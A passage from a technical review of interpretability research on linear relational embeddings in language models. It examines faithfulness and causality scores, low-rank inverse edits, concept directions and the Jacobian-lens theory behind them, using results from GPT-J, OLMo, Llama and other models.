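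With the repeated falsehood, the true object was GPT-J's top token in 2% of cases and the lens's top token in 54%. With the instruction, the figures were 3% and 63%. The true object was among the lens's top three tokens in 71% of cases with the repeated falsehood and 78% with the instruction.

The jump from 2% to 54% is large partly because the prompts were designed to make the first number small. The second number is more informative. It is close to the average faithfulness of 0.59 in ordinary prompts (though that average weights every relation equally), so the bait seems to have little effect on what the map can recover at "England". This is evidence that the fact is in the subject state, because the last "England" comes after at least one statement about Oslo and can attend to it, yet the map still tends to give London.

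Strictly speaking, each of these successes is a failure of faithfulness, because the model's top token is "Oslo". The map instead reproduces the answer GPT-J would give to an ordinary prompt.

The lens is limited as a tool for catching falsehoods. GPT-J is copying a falsehood here, which is very different from deception. In the prompts with the repeated falsehood, the true object is already among the model's own top three tokens 41% of the time, so it can often be found without the lens. The user must also know which relation to check and have a reasonably faithful map for it. Even then, the lens ranks something other than the truth first in roughly four cases out of ten.

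### OLMo 3 7B, three years later

In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues reran the test on OLMo 3 7B. They used the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities, so the relations between word forms, which include GPT-J's best results, have no counterpart. A selection:

| Relation | Facts | Distinct answers | GPT-J | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, comparative | 68 | 57 | 0.98 | – |
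| Verb, past tense | 76 | 76 | 0.95 | – |
| Country, largest city | 24 | 24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Country, capital city | 24 | 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| First name, gender | 19 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Person, sport | 318 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Person, native language | 919 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Person, university | 91 | 69 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Person, instrument | 513 | 6 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Country, currency | 30 | 23 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
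| Landmark, continent | 947 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Landmark, country | 836 | 91 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Company, headquarters | 674 | 163 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Person, mother | 994 | 962 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Company, CEO | 298 | 287 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Nineteen of the 28 scores are higher than for GPT-J, and the average rises from 0.52 to about 0.65. The two columns come from rather different procedures, so the increase does not establish that newer models decode relations more linearly.

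For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers and six scale factors, and reported the best of the 36 combinations on the same subjects that they used to choose it. They call the result an in-sample estimate. The score also covers every subject in the relation, including the eight reference subjects and the eight worked examples. Hernandez and colleagues instead chose the layer that gave the best results when they edited the model's answer, and used a single scale factor for all of GPT-J's relations. They therefore tuned for causality and measured faithfulness at the same settings. Unlike Hernandez and colleagues' scores, the OLMo scores include facts that the model gets wrong, which would tend to lower them, if anything.

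Picking the best of 36 combinations can raise the score quite a lot for small relations. With 24 countries, one country changes the score by 0.04, so the identical scores for capitals are partly a coincidence. Picking the best combination can't add much for landmarks and their countries, because with 836 subjects the standard error of a score of 0.80 is only about 0.014. Luck in the selection therefore doesn't explain a rise of 0.44. Either OLMo's computation is closer to affine for this relation, or the layer that suited editing in GPT-J was a poor one for reading out countries. These scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

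The 22 countries on which Rohweder and colleagues tested the bias are a harder test for capitals. The capital isn't the largest city in any of them, and OLMo names both cities correctly for all 22. With the layer and scale factor fixed, the map gave the right capital for only 12. It was right for 7 of the 9 countries already in the dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which texts mention less often. Some errors have a recognizable logic, such as Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland, while for Kazakhstan the map returned the country's name. The 0.88 comes from a short list of mostly prominent countries, so it isn't a reliable figure for countries in general.

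### Shared first tokens

Faithfulness compares only first tokens, so a map can match the model without identifying the object. For example, if the model is about to write "University of Michigan", a map whose top token is "University" counts as a match.

Hernandez and colleagues checked how often different objects in a relation begin with the same token. In 26 of the 47 relations, no two objects do so with any of their three models. On average, GPT-J's tokenizer yields 93 distinct first tokens for every 100 distinct objects. But overlap is common in a few relations. The 962 mothers have only 380 distinct first tokens among them, the 968 fathers have 400, and the 69 universities have 37.

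For parents, the collisions hardly affect the conclusion, because they can only raise the scores, which are close to the floor anyway. They matter more for universities. Rohweder and colleagues report that 29 of the 69 universities have names beginning with "University", and that OLMo outputs this token as its answer for 54 of the 91 people. A map that always returned "University" would therefore have a faithfulness of 54/91, or 0.59, which is also the actual map's score. The actual map may do more than that, but its score is no evidence that it does, and GPT-J's 0.64 is suspect for the same reason.

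Relations between word forms have a related problem that a count of collisions doesn't detect. Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation, and found that the map for "word, first letter" does well on superlatives. They attribute this to many superlatives beginning with the same token as the adjective. If a tokenizer splits "harshest" into "harsh" and "est", the map can score by repeating the subject, and there is no collision to count because "harsh" differs from every other first token on the list. This probably accounts for some of the 0.93 for superlatives, and perhaps some of the 0.98 for comparatives.

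The most striking artifact involved numbers. On OLMo, the maps for presidents' years of birth and of election both reached a faithfulness of 1.000. Rohweder and colleagues found that the tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so the model and the map were counted as agreeing when both had only predicted the space. When they put the space at the end of the prompt, so that the next token had to be a digit string, faithfulness fell to 0.74 and 0.79. These figures still overstate faithfulness, because the first token now contains three digits and the map gets full credit for the right decade. Hernandez and colleagues had left out both relations for LLaMA-13B, where every digit is its own token and almost all the years begin with "1".

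### Majority guessing

A map can also score well by always giving the most common answer. Merullo and colleagues excluded "landmark, continent" from their analysis because 74% of the landmarks are in Antarctica. The map for GPT-J scores 0.56 on this relation. Even if all of GPT-J's mistakes were about Antarctic landmarks, "Antarctica" would still be the right answer for about 69% of the facts that remain after filtering, so the map does worse here than always answering "Antarctica" would. Hernandez and colleagues compared their scores with random guessing, which is easier to beat.

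Merullo and colleagues preferred causality to faithfulness as a measure because of a related problem in early versions of OLMo. These models often predict the same token whatever the subject, and a map that does the same is highly faithful to them.

Setting the scale factor to zero gives a rough check on whether majority guessing explains GPT-J's overall result. The matrix then drops out, and the map returns the same token for every subject in a relation. Average faithfulness falls to 0.17, compared with 0.59 for the full map. That token isn't necessarily the most common answer, so the best constant guess might score somewhat higher than 0.17.

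Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, properly compared maps with a baseline that always gives the model's most frequent answer, though they fitted the maps by regression. They used 28 relations and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested only on held-out facts that the model gets right. The maps scored between 0.53 and 0.56 on average, and the baseline scored 0.20. Christ and colleagues trained compressed maps for 79 relations at once and found a smaller margin, 0.42 against 0.30. Despite the higher average, their maps did worse than the baseline in 22 relations, tied with it in 8 and beat it in 49.

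One can spot some of the risky relations before estimating any map. Valer and colleagues propose a score that depends only on the model's answers. Let $p_i$ be the model's probabilities over the possible answers for subject $i$, let $\bar{p}$ be their average over all subjects, and let $H$ be the entropy, scaled to run from 0 (certainty) to 1 (all answers equally likely). The collapse score is

$$1 - H(\bar{p}) + \overline{H(p_i)}$$

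where the last term is the average entropy of the individual answers. If the model gives the same probabilities for every subject, the two entropies cancel and the score is 1. If it answers each subject with certainty and uses all the answers equally often, the score is 0. When Valer and colleagues asked Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) whether sentences were subjective, the score was 0.91, so a constant would have imitated the model quite well. For the tense of a sentence it was 0.05.

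### The model's answer or the true one

Papers define faithfulness differently. Christ and colleagues define it as agreement with the true object, and by that definition Jacobian maps for GPT-J, again estimated from eight examples, average 0.41. The original 0.59 measures agreement with the model's own answer, so the lower average does not show a failure to replicate it. If a test of agreement with the true object includes facts that GPT-J gets wrong, even a perfect copy of GPT-J can score no higher than GPT-J does. That maximum would be about 0.19 for the relation between a person and their mother.

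Agreement with the model has the opposite weakness, since a map can be faithful to a model that isn't doing the task. Valer and colleagues estimated a Jacobian map for Gemma 2 on identifying which of twenty languages a sentence is in. The map's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.48 against the model's answers and 0.01 against the true languages. With the prompt template that the method requires, Gemma's answers were concentrated on "Arabic" and "Swahili". Llama 3.1's answers about subjective sentences were similarly skewed toward "False". From the 0.48 alone, one might have concluded that Gemma's knowledge of languages is partly linear.

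They also use a stricter definition, in which a linear readout has to reproduce the model's probabilities over all the relevant answers, not just its top token. Hernandez and colleagues had listed this as future work, since many questions have several acceptable answers (a fruit can have more than one color). The Jacobian map came reasonably close on one of the four tasks, telling true statements from false ones, though that task has only two possible answers. On Gemma 2, its F1 against the model's answers was 0.92, and the divergence between the two sets of probabilities was 0.10, where 0 would be a perfect match.

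### Names that the model takes for someone else

Rohweder and colleagues used a Jacobian from the neutral prompt "{} is known for" to read out what OLMo associates with each name. For Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the top token was "whistlebl". A law firm called Thommessen is known for digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit a rabbi named Henry Sobel much better. The star "rho01 Cnc" produced "machining" and "manufacturing", since CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. The last few tokens of a name seem to determine what the model associates with the name, and a first name like "Rolf" doesn't always correct the mistake.

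How a mix-up affects faithfulness depends on the definition. If the benchmark is the true object, a mix-up counts as an error of the map, even though the map may have decoded the subject state correctly. If the benchmark is the model's answer, the map can still match it, but we then learn about the law firm rather than the intended subject. The filter that Hernandez and colleagues applied to GPT-J should remove many such cases, because a model that represents the name as a law firm is unlikely to answer "actor". It won't remove all of them, because after several worked examples about actors, "actor" is a decent guess for any name.

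### Which scores hold up

The low scores for mothers, fathers and CEOs are probably the most reliable, because shared first tokens and majority guessing can only raise a score, the GPT-J tests used only facts that the model gets right, and the OLMo scores are just as low despite in-sample tuning. An averaged Jacobian at a single layer doesn't capture how these models recall a CEO.

The claim that nearly half of the relations are linearly decodable is weaker because it depends on relations with few possible answers. In GPT-J's results, 13 of the 19 relations with fewer than 20 distinct answers score above 0.60, compared with only 9 of the 27 relations with 20 or more. Those nine include "person, university" and "person, native language". Always guessing French may be enough to pass 0.60 on the second, since 69 of the 100 people Rohweder and colleagues sampled from it were French speakers.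 GPT-J's score on that relation is 0.65.

In the remaining seven relations (capitals, largest cities, lead singers and their bands, antonyms, comparatives, superlatives and past tenses), hardly any answer occurs more than once or twice, so the map must be using information about the individual subject. Copying may help with some of the word forms, and the countries and bands are few and mostly famous, but a constant answer or a lucky choice of layer can't produce 0.95 on 76 verbs with 76 different past tenses. A small answer set doesn't prove that a map ignores the subject. OLMo's 0.92 for continents is well above the share of landmarks in Antarctica, and its 0.95 for sports comes from 318 athletes. For such relations, the score is evidence for or against linearity only when compared with the majority guess for the same model and subjects.

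## Causality: inverting the map to change the model's answer

A map can give the same answers as the model while using different information. It might predict a musician's instrument from nationality, and no test on real musicians would reveal this as long as the two vary together. Computing the matrix from the model's own derivatives makes this problem less likely, but those derivatives only describe small changes around eight reference subjects. Hernandez and colleagues therefore accept that the encodings behind a high faithfulness score could be "correlative rather than causal".

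Separating the two cases requires changing the subject state and observing the model's output. If the map describes how GPT-J gets from a musician to an instrument, inverting it should give the change to the Miles Davis vector that switches the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar". The causality test applies that change and lets the model finish the prompt. The score is the share of edits after which the intended object is the model's top token.

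### Deriving the edit

Let $s$ and $o$ be the subject and object states for Miles Davis, and $s'$ and $o'$ those for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar. If the map is accurate for both,

$$o = \beta W s + b, \qquad o' = \beta W s' + b$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $o' - o = \beta W(s' - s)$, so the change that leads from one subject state to the other is

$$\Delta s = s' - s = \frac{1}{\beta}\,W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

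Hernandez and colleagues leave out the division by $\beta$ in practice and use

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

The bias has dropped out because it is the same for every subject. Causality is therefore a test of the matrix alone.

The formula needs a whole object state for "guitar", a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the word by itself doesn't determine one. Hernandez and colleagues take it from the model's run on another subject with that answer. The procedure for one pair of musicians is:

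1. Run GPT-J on "Miles Davis plays the". Record $s$ at "Davis" after the chosen layer (layer 9 for this relation) and $o$ at the final "the".
2. Run it on "Cat Stevens plays the" and record $o'$ at the final "the". The subject state $s'$ isn't needed.
3. Compute $\Delta s$ from $o' - o$ and the inverted matrix.
4. Run "Miles Davis plays the" again. After layer 9, replace the vector at "Davis" with $s + \Delta s$, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
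5. Count a success if the top token is now "guitar".

In the faithfulness test, the map replaces the upper layers. In the causality test, those layers all run unchanged, and the map only supplies the vector to add. In one example, GPT-J's continuation changed from "trumpet in his band" to "guitar live with his band".

### Why a low-rank inverse

Inverting the whole matrix works badly, for a reason that two dimensions are enough to show. Let

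$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad o' - o = (1,\ 0.1)$$

The full inverse gives $\Delta s = (0.5,\ 10)$. Most of the wanted change is in the first entry, but the edit is almost entirely in the second, because the second input affects the output so weakly that it must change by 10 to move the output by 0.1. The 0.1 might be an incidental difference between the two runs, and the 0.01 might be mostly estimation error. A change of 10 would also move the state far from any real subject, where a linear approximation is unlikely to hold. Inverting only the larger entry gives the edit $(0.5,\ 0)$, which changes the output by $(1,\ 0)$. This is nearly the wanted change, and the edit is a twentieth of the size.

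For a general matrix, the singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ finds the directions in which to do this. Each input direction $v_k$ (a column of $V$) maps to an output direction $u_k$ (a column of $U$), stretched by a singular value $\sigma_k$. The low-rank pseudoinverse keeps the $\rho$ largest singular values and discards the rest:

$$W^{\dagger} = \sum_{k=1}^{\rho} \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\, v_k u_k^\top$$

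Hernandez and colleagues chose the rank $\rho$ separately for each relation. For GPT-J it ranges from 17 (first name, gender) to 243 (antonyms), out of a possible 4,096. As the rank increases, causality rises until about 256 and then falls, while faithfulness rises and then levels off. This is expected because a tiny singular value has almost no effect when multiplying by $W$ but dominates when multiplying by its inverse.

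Truncation also limits how much of the subject's state the edit can change. Hernandez and colleagues describe $s + \Delta s$ as an approximation of $s'$. For instruments, though, the best rank is 198, so the edit can change the state only in the 198 directions that the matrix responds to most. The result is more like a hybrid, with Cat Stevens's state in those directions and Miles Davis's unchanged state in the other 3,898.

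### Results for GPT-J

Causality averaged 0.81 over the 46 relations. It was above 0.90 in 24 of them and below 0.50 in six. A selection, with the rank of the inverse:

| Relation | Rank | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, capital city | 68 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Adjective, superlative | 143 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Country, currency | 88 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Person, university | 153 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
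| Person, instrument | 198 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Landmark, country | 97 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Person, mother | 170 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Company, CEO | 173 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Star, constellation | 152 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The 0.81 can be judged against the result of pasting in the real subject state of Cat Stevens, because a perfect map would make the edit do just as well. Hernandez and colleagues call this substitution the oracle and treat it as an upper bound. For the relations they plotted, the edit's success closely follows the oracle's across layers, including the peaks and dips.

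Hernandez and colleagues also tried replacing $s$ with two vectors that stand for "guitar": the object state $o'$ itself and the decoder head's row for the token "guitar". If the edit simply wrote "guitar" into the position of "Davis", and later attention copied it to the end of the prompt, either vector should have worked as well. The results of these insertions didn't track the oracle in the same way, so the edit isn't merely writing the answer in the form that the decoder head reads. The controls can't rule out that it writes the answer in another form that suits the middle layers.

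### Why editing is easier than reading

Causality exceeds faithfulness in 44 of the 46 relations. The exceptions are comparatives, where both scores are near their maximum, and constellations. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the linear approximation is often good enough for an edit even when it doesn't fully capture the model's computation.

The design of the two tests explains a good deal of the gap between their scores. In the faithfulness test, the map has to pick the answer out of 50,000 tokens using only the subject state. In the causality test, the answer is an input, because $o'$ comes from a run in which the model already produced "guitar". An error in the bias doesn't affect the edit, since the bias cancels. The edited state only needs to be close enough to that of a guitarist for the upper layers to produce "guitar", nonlinearly if necessary. An edit can therefore change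 the model's answer for a company's CEO 31% of the time, even though the map gives the right CEO only 6% of the time. For currencies, the causality score of 0.98 is good evidence that the matrix finds directions that influence the answer, but much weaker evidence that the computation is nearly affine, since the map at the same layer returns the right currency for only 58% of countries.

The settings also favor causality, because Hernandez and colleagues picked the layer and rank that gave each relation its highest causality. Averaging over 24 draws of reference subjects limits the effect of luck, but 0.81 is still the score after searching for the best layer and rank.

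Across relations in GPT-J, faithfulness and causality scores correlate at 0.84, which Hernandez and colleagues take to mean that maps with causal influence are also faithful. The correlations for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B are 0.85 and 0.83. Choosing GPT-J's settings for the best faithfulness lowers the correlation to 0.74, partly because edits stop working before the readout does as layers get deeper. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the scale factor, 2.25, for the best agreement between the two scores. With a scale factor of 1, the correlation is 0.58. The scores are clearly related, but 0.84 is close to the most favorable figure available.

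### The missing division by β

With $\beta = 2.25$, the derivation calls for an edit less than half as long as the one Hernandez and colleagues use. If we apply the map to their edited state (with a full inverse, for simplicity), we get

$$\beta W(s + \Delta s) + b = o + 2.25\,(o' - o)$$

So according to the map, the edit should overshoot Cat Stevens's object state by more than the distance between the two musicians' states. The paper reports that edits need this extra length to work well but doesn't give a reason.

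This is odd, because the scale factor is meant to correct for $W$ underestimating the slope, and a steeper slope should require a smaller change. One possible explanation is that truncating the inverse discards part of $\Delta s$, which may leave it too short. Another is that the edit replaces only one vector. The states at "Davis" in the layers below still encode Miles Davis, and later positions have already attended to them, so the edit may need to outweigh that information. The scoring also doesn't penalize overshooting, since moving further from "trumpet" towards "guitar" usually leaves "guitar" as the top prediction.

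The causality test therefore provides some evidence about the directions in $W$ but very little about its scale. A map could pass even if its slope were wrong by a factor of two.

### Why Merullo and colleagues prefer causality

Despite these complications, Merullo and colleagues generally rely on causality in their analysis and use it to choose the layer. A map that returns the same token for every subject can be highly faithful to an early version of OLMo, but it fails the causality test because its matrix gives no direction that leads to a different object.

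A small answer set can still inflate the causality score. GPT-J scores 1.00 on the two relations between an occupation and a gender or age, but each has only two possible answers, so any edit that displaces the original answer has a fair chance of producing the other one. The 0.99 for superlatives is more impressive because the edit has to produce one particular word out of 79.

### Edits that work through a dormant direction

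A successful edit shows that the model's answer responds to a direction, but not that the model normally uses that direction to tell subjects apart. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how editing part of a hidden vector can change the answer through a direction the model doesn't normally use.

A model might represent prompt A as the vector $(1, 0)$ and prompt B as $(-1, 0)$. Later layers ignore the first entry but respond to the second, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant because it is the same in both prompts. Replacing B's component along the diagonal, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with A's adds $(1, 1)$ to B's vector and gives $(0, 1)$. The output changes because the second entry is now 1, a value it has in neither prompt. The edit has created a signal that the model wasn't using, but the result makes it look as if the diagonal carried the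 information that distinguishes A from B.

They found a real case in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task they studied. They also argue that this can explain why editing a layer's weights sometimes changes a fact that the layer doesn't store.

The low-rank inverse mostly avoids directions that the later layers ignore, because the Jacobian is close to zero there, but it can still use dormant ones. The Jacobian measures how the output would respond to a change in some direction, not whether musicians actually differ in that direction, and the edit is computed from $o' - o$ without using $s'$. One could check for dormant directions by comparing $\Delta s$ with the real difference $s' - s$ along the same directions. Equal success rates for the edit and the oracle don't rule them out, since two different vectors can lead to the same token. It is somewhat reassuring that the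 subject state is part of the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely than inside an MLP.

Causality doesn't measure whether an edit changes anything it shouldn't. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, by Canby, Davies and colleagues, distinguishes completeness, how thoroughly an intervention changes the property it targets, from selectivity, how little it changes other properties, and finds a tradeoff between them. An edit that turned Miles Davis into Cat Stevens in every respect, including birthplace, would get a perfect causality score, and this is the edit the oracle makes. Ravfogel and colleagues did test selectivity, in small synthetic transformers. They used a truncated pseudoinverse of a fitted readout to swap one attribute of a subject, and also checked whether the model's answers for the other relations stayed the same.

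### Concept directions

The edit described so far belongs to a particular pair of subjects. In Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, the same inverse yields one reusable direction for each answer, such as "located in the country: France". One takes the object states $o_i$ of training examples whose answer is France, maps them back to the subject side, averages them, and rescales the result to length 1:

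$$v_{\text{France}} \propto \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} W^{\dagger}(o_i - b)$$

Chanin and colleagues call this a linear relational concept (LRC). Because it only has to be a direction, the scale factor is irrelevant, and the object state no longer has to be one that the decoder head can convert to a token. They could therefore take the object state from an earlier layer (layer 21 instead of the last one in Llama 2 7B) and average it over all the object's tokens, which helps distinguish names that share a first token.

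An LRC can be used as a classifier, which predicts the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the subject's hidden state. It can also be used to change the model's answer. To make the model place Paris in Germany, one subtracts the direction for France from the hidden state at the last subject token and adds the direction for Germany, scaling the change in proportion to the hidden state's length. The edit is made at every layer so that later tokens have no unedited state to attend to.

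The natural baselines are directions from a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is a standard trained probe, and the average of the subject states for each answer.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 7B: causality | GPT-J: accuracy | GPT-J: causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRC | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| LRC, first token and final layer only | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
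| Average subject state | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Most of the LRC's lead over the SVM in classification accuracy on Llama 2 comes from the changes on the object side. With the original choice of first token and final layer, the LRC is level with the SVM. On GPT-J the difference in accuracy isn't statistically significant, and in one of the five data splits the SVM was significantly better. The LRC's lead in causality is much more robust. It was significant in every split for both models, and it doesn't depend on using the earlier object layer. This pattern is consistent with derivatives picking out the directions a model uses, while a probe picks out whatever separates the classes.

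These causality scores aren't comparable with the 0.81 that Hernandez and colleagues report. Chanin and colleagues count a success when the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third token ranks first. Merullo and colleagues call the stricter criterion, which requires the new object to rank first, "hard" causality. Chanin and colleagues also exclude one-to-one relations such as capitals, because training a direction for Paris uses the only country with that capital, leaving none for testing.

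The inverse again worked best at a rank of about 200, which discards more than 95% of the dimensions. A stranger result concerns the choice of examples. When they estimated the map from a single example, directions for France were far better if that example was a city in some other country. Accuracy on Llama 2 was 0.69 with a different object and 0.31 with the same one. Chanin and colleagues don't know why, and suspect a regularizing effect. The formula suggests another reason. With one example, $b = o_1 - Ws_1$. If the same example also supplies the object state for France, then

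$$W^{\dagger}(o_1 - b) = W^{\dagger}W s_1$$

The object state cancels, leaving the city's own subject state, restricted to the directions that the inverse keeps. If the example comes from another country, the difference between the two object states remains, and that difference distinguishes France from other countries.

### Concept hierarchies

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studies relations that form chains, such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. The method follows Chanin and colleagues, with Jacobians averaged over eight examples and a separate map for each step of the chain in each of five domains (locations, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics). The evaluation is stricter than in the earlier studies because Sakata and colleagues chose the layers, rank and edit strength on one part of the data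 and tested on whole held-out branches. For locations, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the directions reached an accuracy of 0.75 and a causality of 0.56, compared with 0.55 and 0.35 for an SVM. Across four models and five domains, they had the best accuracy in all 20 combinations and the best causality in 18. Random directions of the same length had a causality of only 0.0014, so disturbing the state does not by itself explain the effect. The best ranks were between 150 and 250, as before.

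The results depended heavily on the prompt format. The 0.56 comes from multiple-choice questions. With plain sentences ending in "is part of" or "is a", which are closer to the prompts Hernandez and colleagues used, the average over the five domains was 0.80 (0.63 for the SVM).

The gap between accuracy and causality was also the reverse of the one in GPT-J. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, accuracy was 0.76 and causality 0.12. The map usually recovered the right parent from the subject state, but moving the state along the same directions rarely changed the answer. Sakata and colleagues found a similar gap when they used a single map for all domains and steps on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy was still 0.66, but causality fell to 0.36. Directions that suffice for classification seem to transfer between domains much better than directions that control the output.

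Another test was whether the model's related answers agree with an edit. If an edit changes Tokyo's country from Japan to France, the model should also place Tokyo in Western Europe and in Europe. In one successful case, an edit that moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also moved it from Western Asia to Northern Africa and from Asia to Africa. For locations in Llama 3.1 8B, when the new country was on another continent, the edit changed the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. The corresponding figures for the SVM were 14%, 33% and 37%. When the new country was in the same region, the region and continent stayed correct in 85% of cases.

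The expected consequences of an edit therefore appeared more often than the intended change itself. This suggests that many of the edits shift a place towards Europe or Africa in general without tying it to a particular country. Across the five domains, 2,635 of the 4,035 intended changes failed, and in 86% of those failures the top-ranked option stayed the same.

Sakata and colleagues also measured selectivity by applying each edit to an item it shouldn't affect. For example, an edit from Japan to France shouldn't change the model's answer about a city in a third country. On Llama 3.1 8B, 21% of previously correct answers became wrong, about the same as the 19% for the SVM, whose edits succeeded much less often.

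## The case for fitting the map instead of differentiating the model

The obvious way to test whether any affine map takes musicians to their instruments is to run the model on many musicians, record the subject and object states, and find the affine map that best fits these pairs. A derivative computed at Miles Davis's subject state is an odd choice for this, because it describes only tiny changes around that state, and other musicians' states are further away.

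A toy case shows how derivatives can give a poor approximation even when an affine map fits perfectly. Suppose the subject state is a single number, −1 for every guitarist and +1 for every trumpeter, and the model computes $F(s) = \tanh(3s)$, an S-shaped function that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The outputs are −0.995 and 0.995. A line with slope 0.995 passes through both points, so an affine map reproduces the model perfectly for every subject. But both points lie on the flat parts, where the derivative is only 0.03. The averaged tangents therefore give −0.03 and 0.03, which barely separates the two groups. Multiplying by about 34 would fix this because there is only one slope to correct. With thousands of dimensions, the slopes may be too small by different amounts in different directions, in which case no single factor can correct them all.

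A low score for a Jacobian map is therefore compatible with a good affine map that the derivatives didn't find.

### When the two methods agree

The standard way to fit an affine map is least squares, which minimizes the average squared distance between $F(s)$ and $Ws + b$. The solution is

$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(F(s), s)\,\mathrm{Cov}(s)^{-1}, \qquad b^* = \mathbb{E}[F(s)] - W^*\,\mathbb{E}[s]$$

Fitting $W^*$ involves no derivatives. But if the subject states follow a normal distribution, $W^*$ equals the average Jacobian exactly, by Stein's lemma.

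In one dimension the proof takes a few lines. Let $s$ be normal with mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and density $p$. The derivative of a normal density is $p'(s) = -\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(s)$. Integration by parts then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[F'(s)] = \int F'(s)\,p(s)\,ds = -\int F(s)\,p'(s)\,ds = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int F(s)\,(s-\mu)\,p(s)\,ds = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F(s), s)}{\sigma^2}$$

which is the least-squares slope. (The boundary term vanishes as long as $F$ doesn't grow too fast.) The same argument works in any number of dimensions.

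In the toy case, the subjects at −1 and +1 have mean 0 and variance 1. If we replace them with normally distributed subjects with the same mean and variance, the average derivative rises from 0.03 to 0.76, because many subjects now fall on the steep middle part of the curve. The least-squares slope falls from 0.995 to the same 0.76.

The lemma covers only the slope. For $F(s) = s^2$ with mean 3 and variance 1, both methods give a slope of 6. Least squares gives a constant of −8. The bias formula in the appendix by Hernandez and colleagues uses the same $W$ for every subject and also gives −8, but their main formula averages the tangents and gives −10. So even if subject states were normally distributed, the usual Jacobian map would not quite be the best-fitting one.

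In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) used the lemma to explain the Jacobian lens, a close relative of the LRE. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the lens in 2026 as a way to read hidden states. It has no bias term, and it averages Jacobians over a large, varied collection of prompts and output positions rather than over the subjects of one relation. Yan and colleagues argue that this averaging turns many local approximations into something close to the best global linear readout.

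### Subject states are not normal

How close it comes depends on the distribution. Yan and colleagues also derive the exact gap between the two matrices for states that aren't normal:

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(F(s) - \mathbb{E}[F(s)])\,r(s)^\top\bigr], \qquad r(s) = \nabla \log p(s) + \mathrm{Cov}(s)^{-1}(s - \mathbb{E}[s])$$

The vector $r(s)$ measures how far the density departs from a normal one at $s$, and it is zero everywhere only for a normal distribution. The gap is large when the model's output covaries with $r(s)$. It also disappears for any distribution if $F$ is exactly affine.

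Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the errors from curvature and non-normality both shrink as the layer gets closer to the output. LREs usually take the subject representation from the lower half of the model, where these errors are larger.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to using Stein's lemma at all. The lemma assumes normally distributed inputs, but hidden states in transformers are far from normal, with heavy tails and a few entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The assumption is even harder to defend for a single relation, because the 24 countries in the dataset are 24 separate points, and musicians may well cluster by instrument or genre, as in the toy case.

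They also point out that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any of the Jacobians in it. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right both preserve the length of every vector, but their average sends every vector to zero. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues compared the 100 largest singular values of individual Jacobians with those of the average and found a clear mismatch. Their prompts ranged from Wikipedia to Python code, so eight prompts about musicians would probably give more similar Jacobians.

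Their alternative account describes what survives the averaging. Adapted to an LRE, it says that for any direction $v$ in the subject state,

$$\lVert Wv \rVert = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert J_i v \rVert}_{\text{average effect}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\bigl\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i v \bigr\rVert}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert J_i v \rVert}}_{\text{consistency}}$$

where the second factor lies between 0 and 1. Directions that change the output in the same way for all reference subjects keep their full strength, and directions whose effect depends on the subject cancel out. That is arguably what one wants from a map that stands for a relation, but it differs from the criterion of least squares, which is how well the map predicts the outputs.

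### Why regression lost in the original experiments

The regression that Hernandez and colleagues fitted to eight examples was less faithful than the Jacobian map in all four categories of relations.

The least-squares formula can't be used with so few examples because it requires inverting the estimated covariance matrix. Eight points differ from their mean in at most seven directions, so this 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has rank at most 7 and no inverse. The usual remedy is to take the smallest matrix that fits the examples. Differences between musicians outside those seven directions then don't affect the output, which is always a weighted combination of the eight training object states, with weights that add up to 1.

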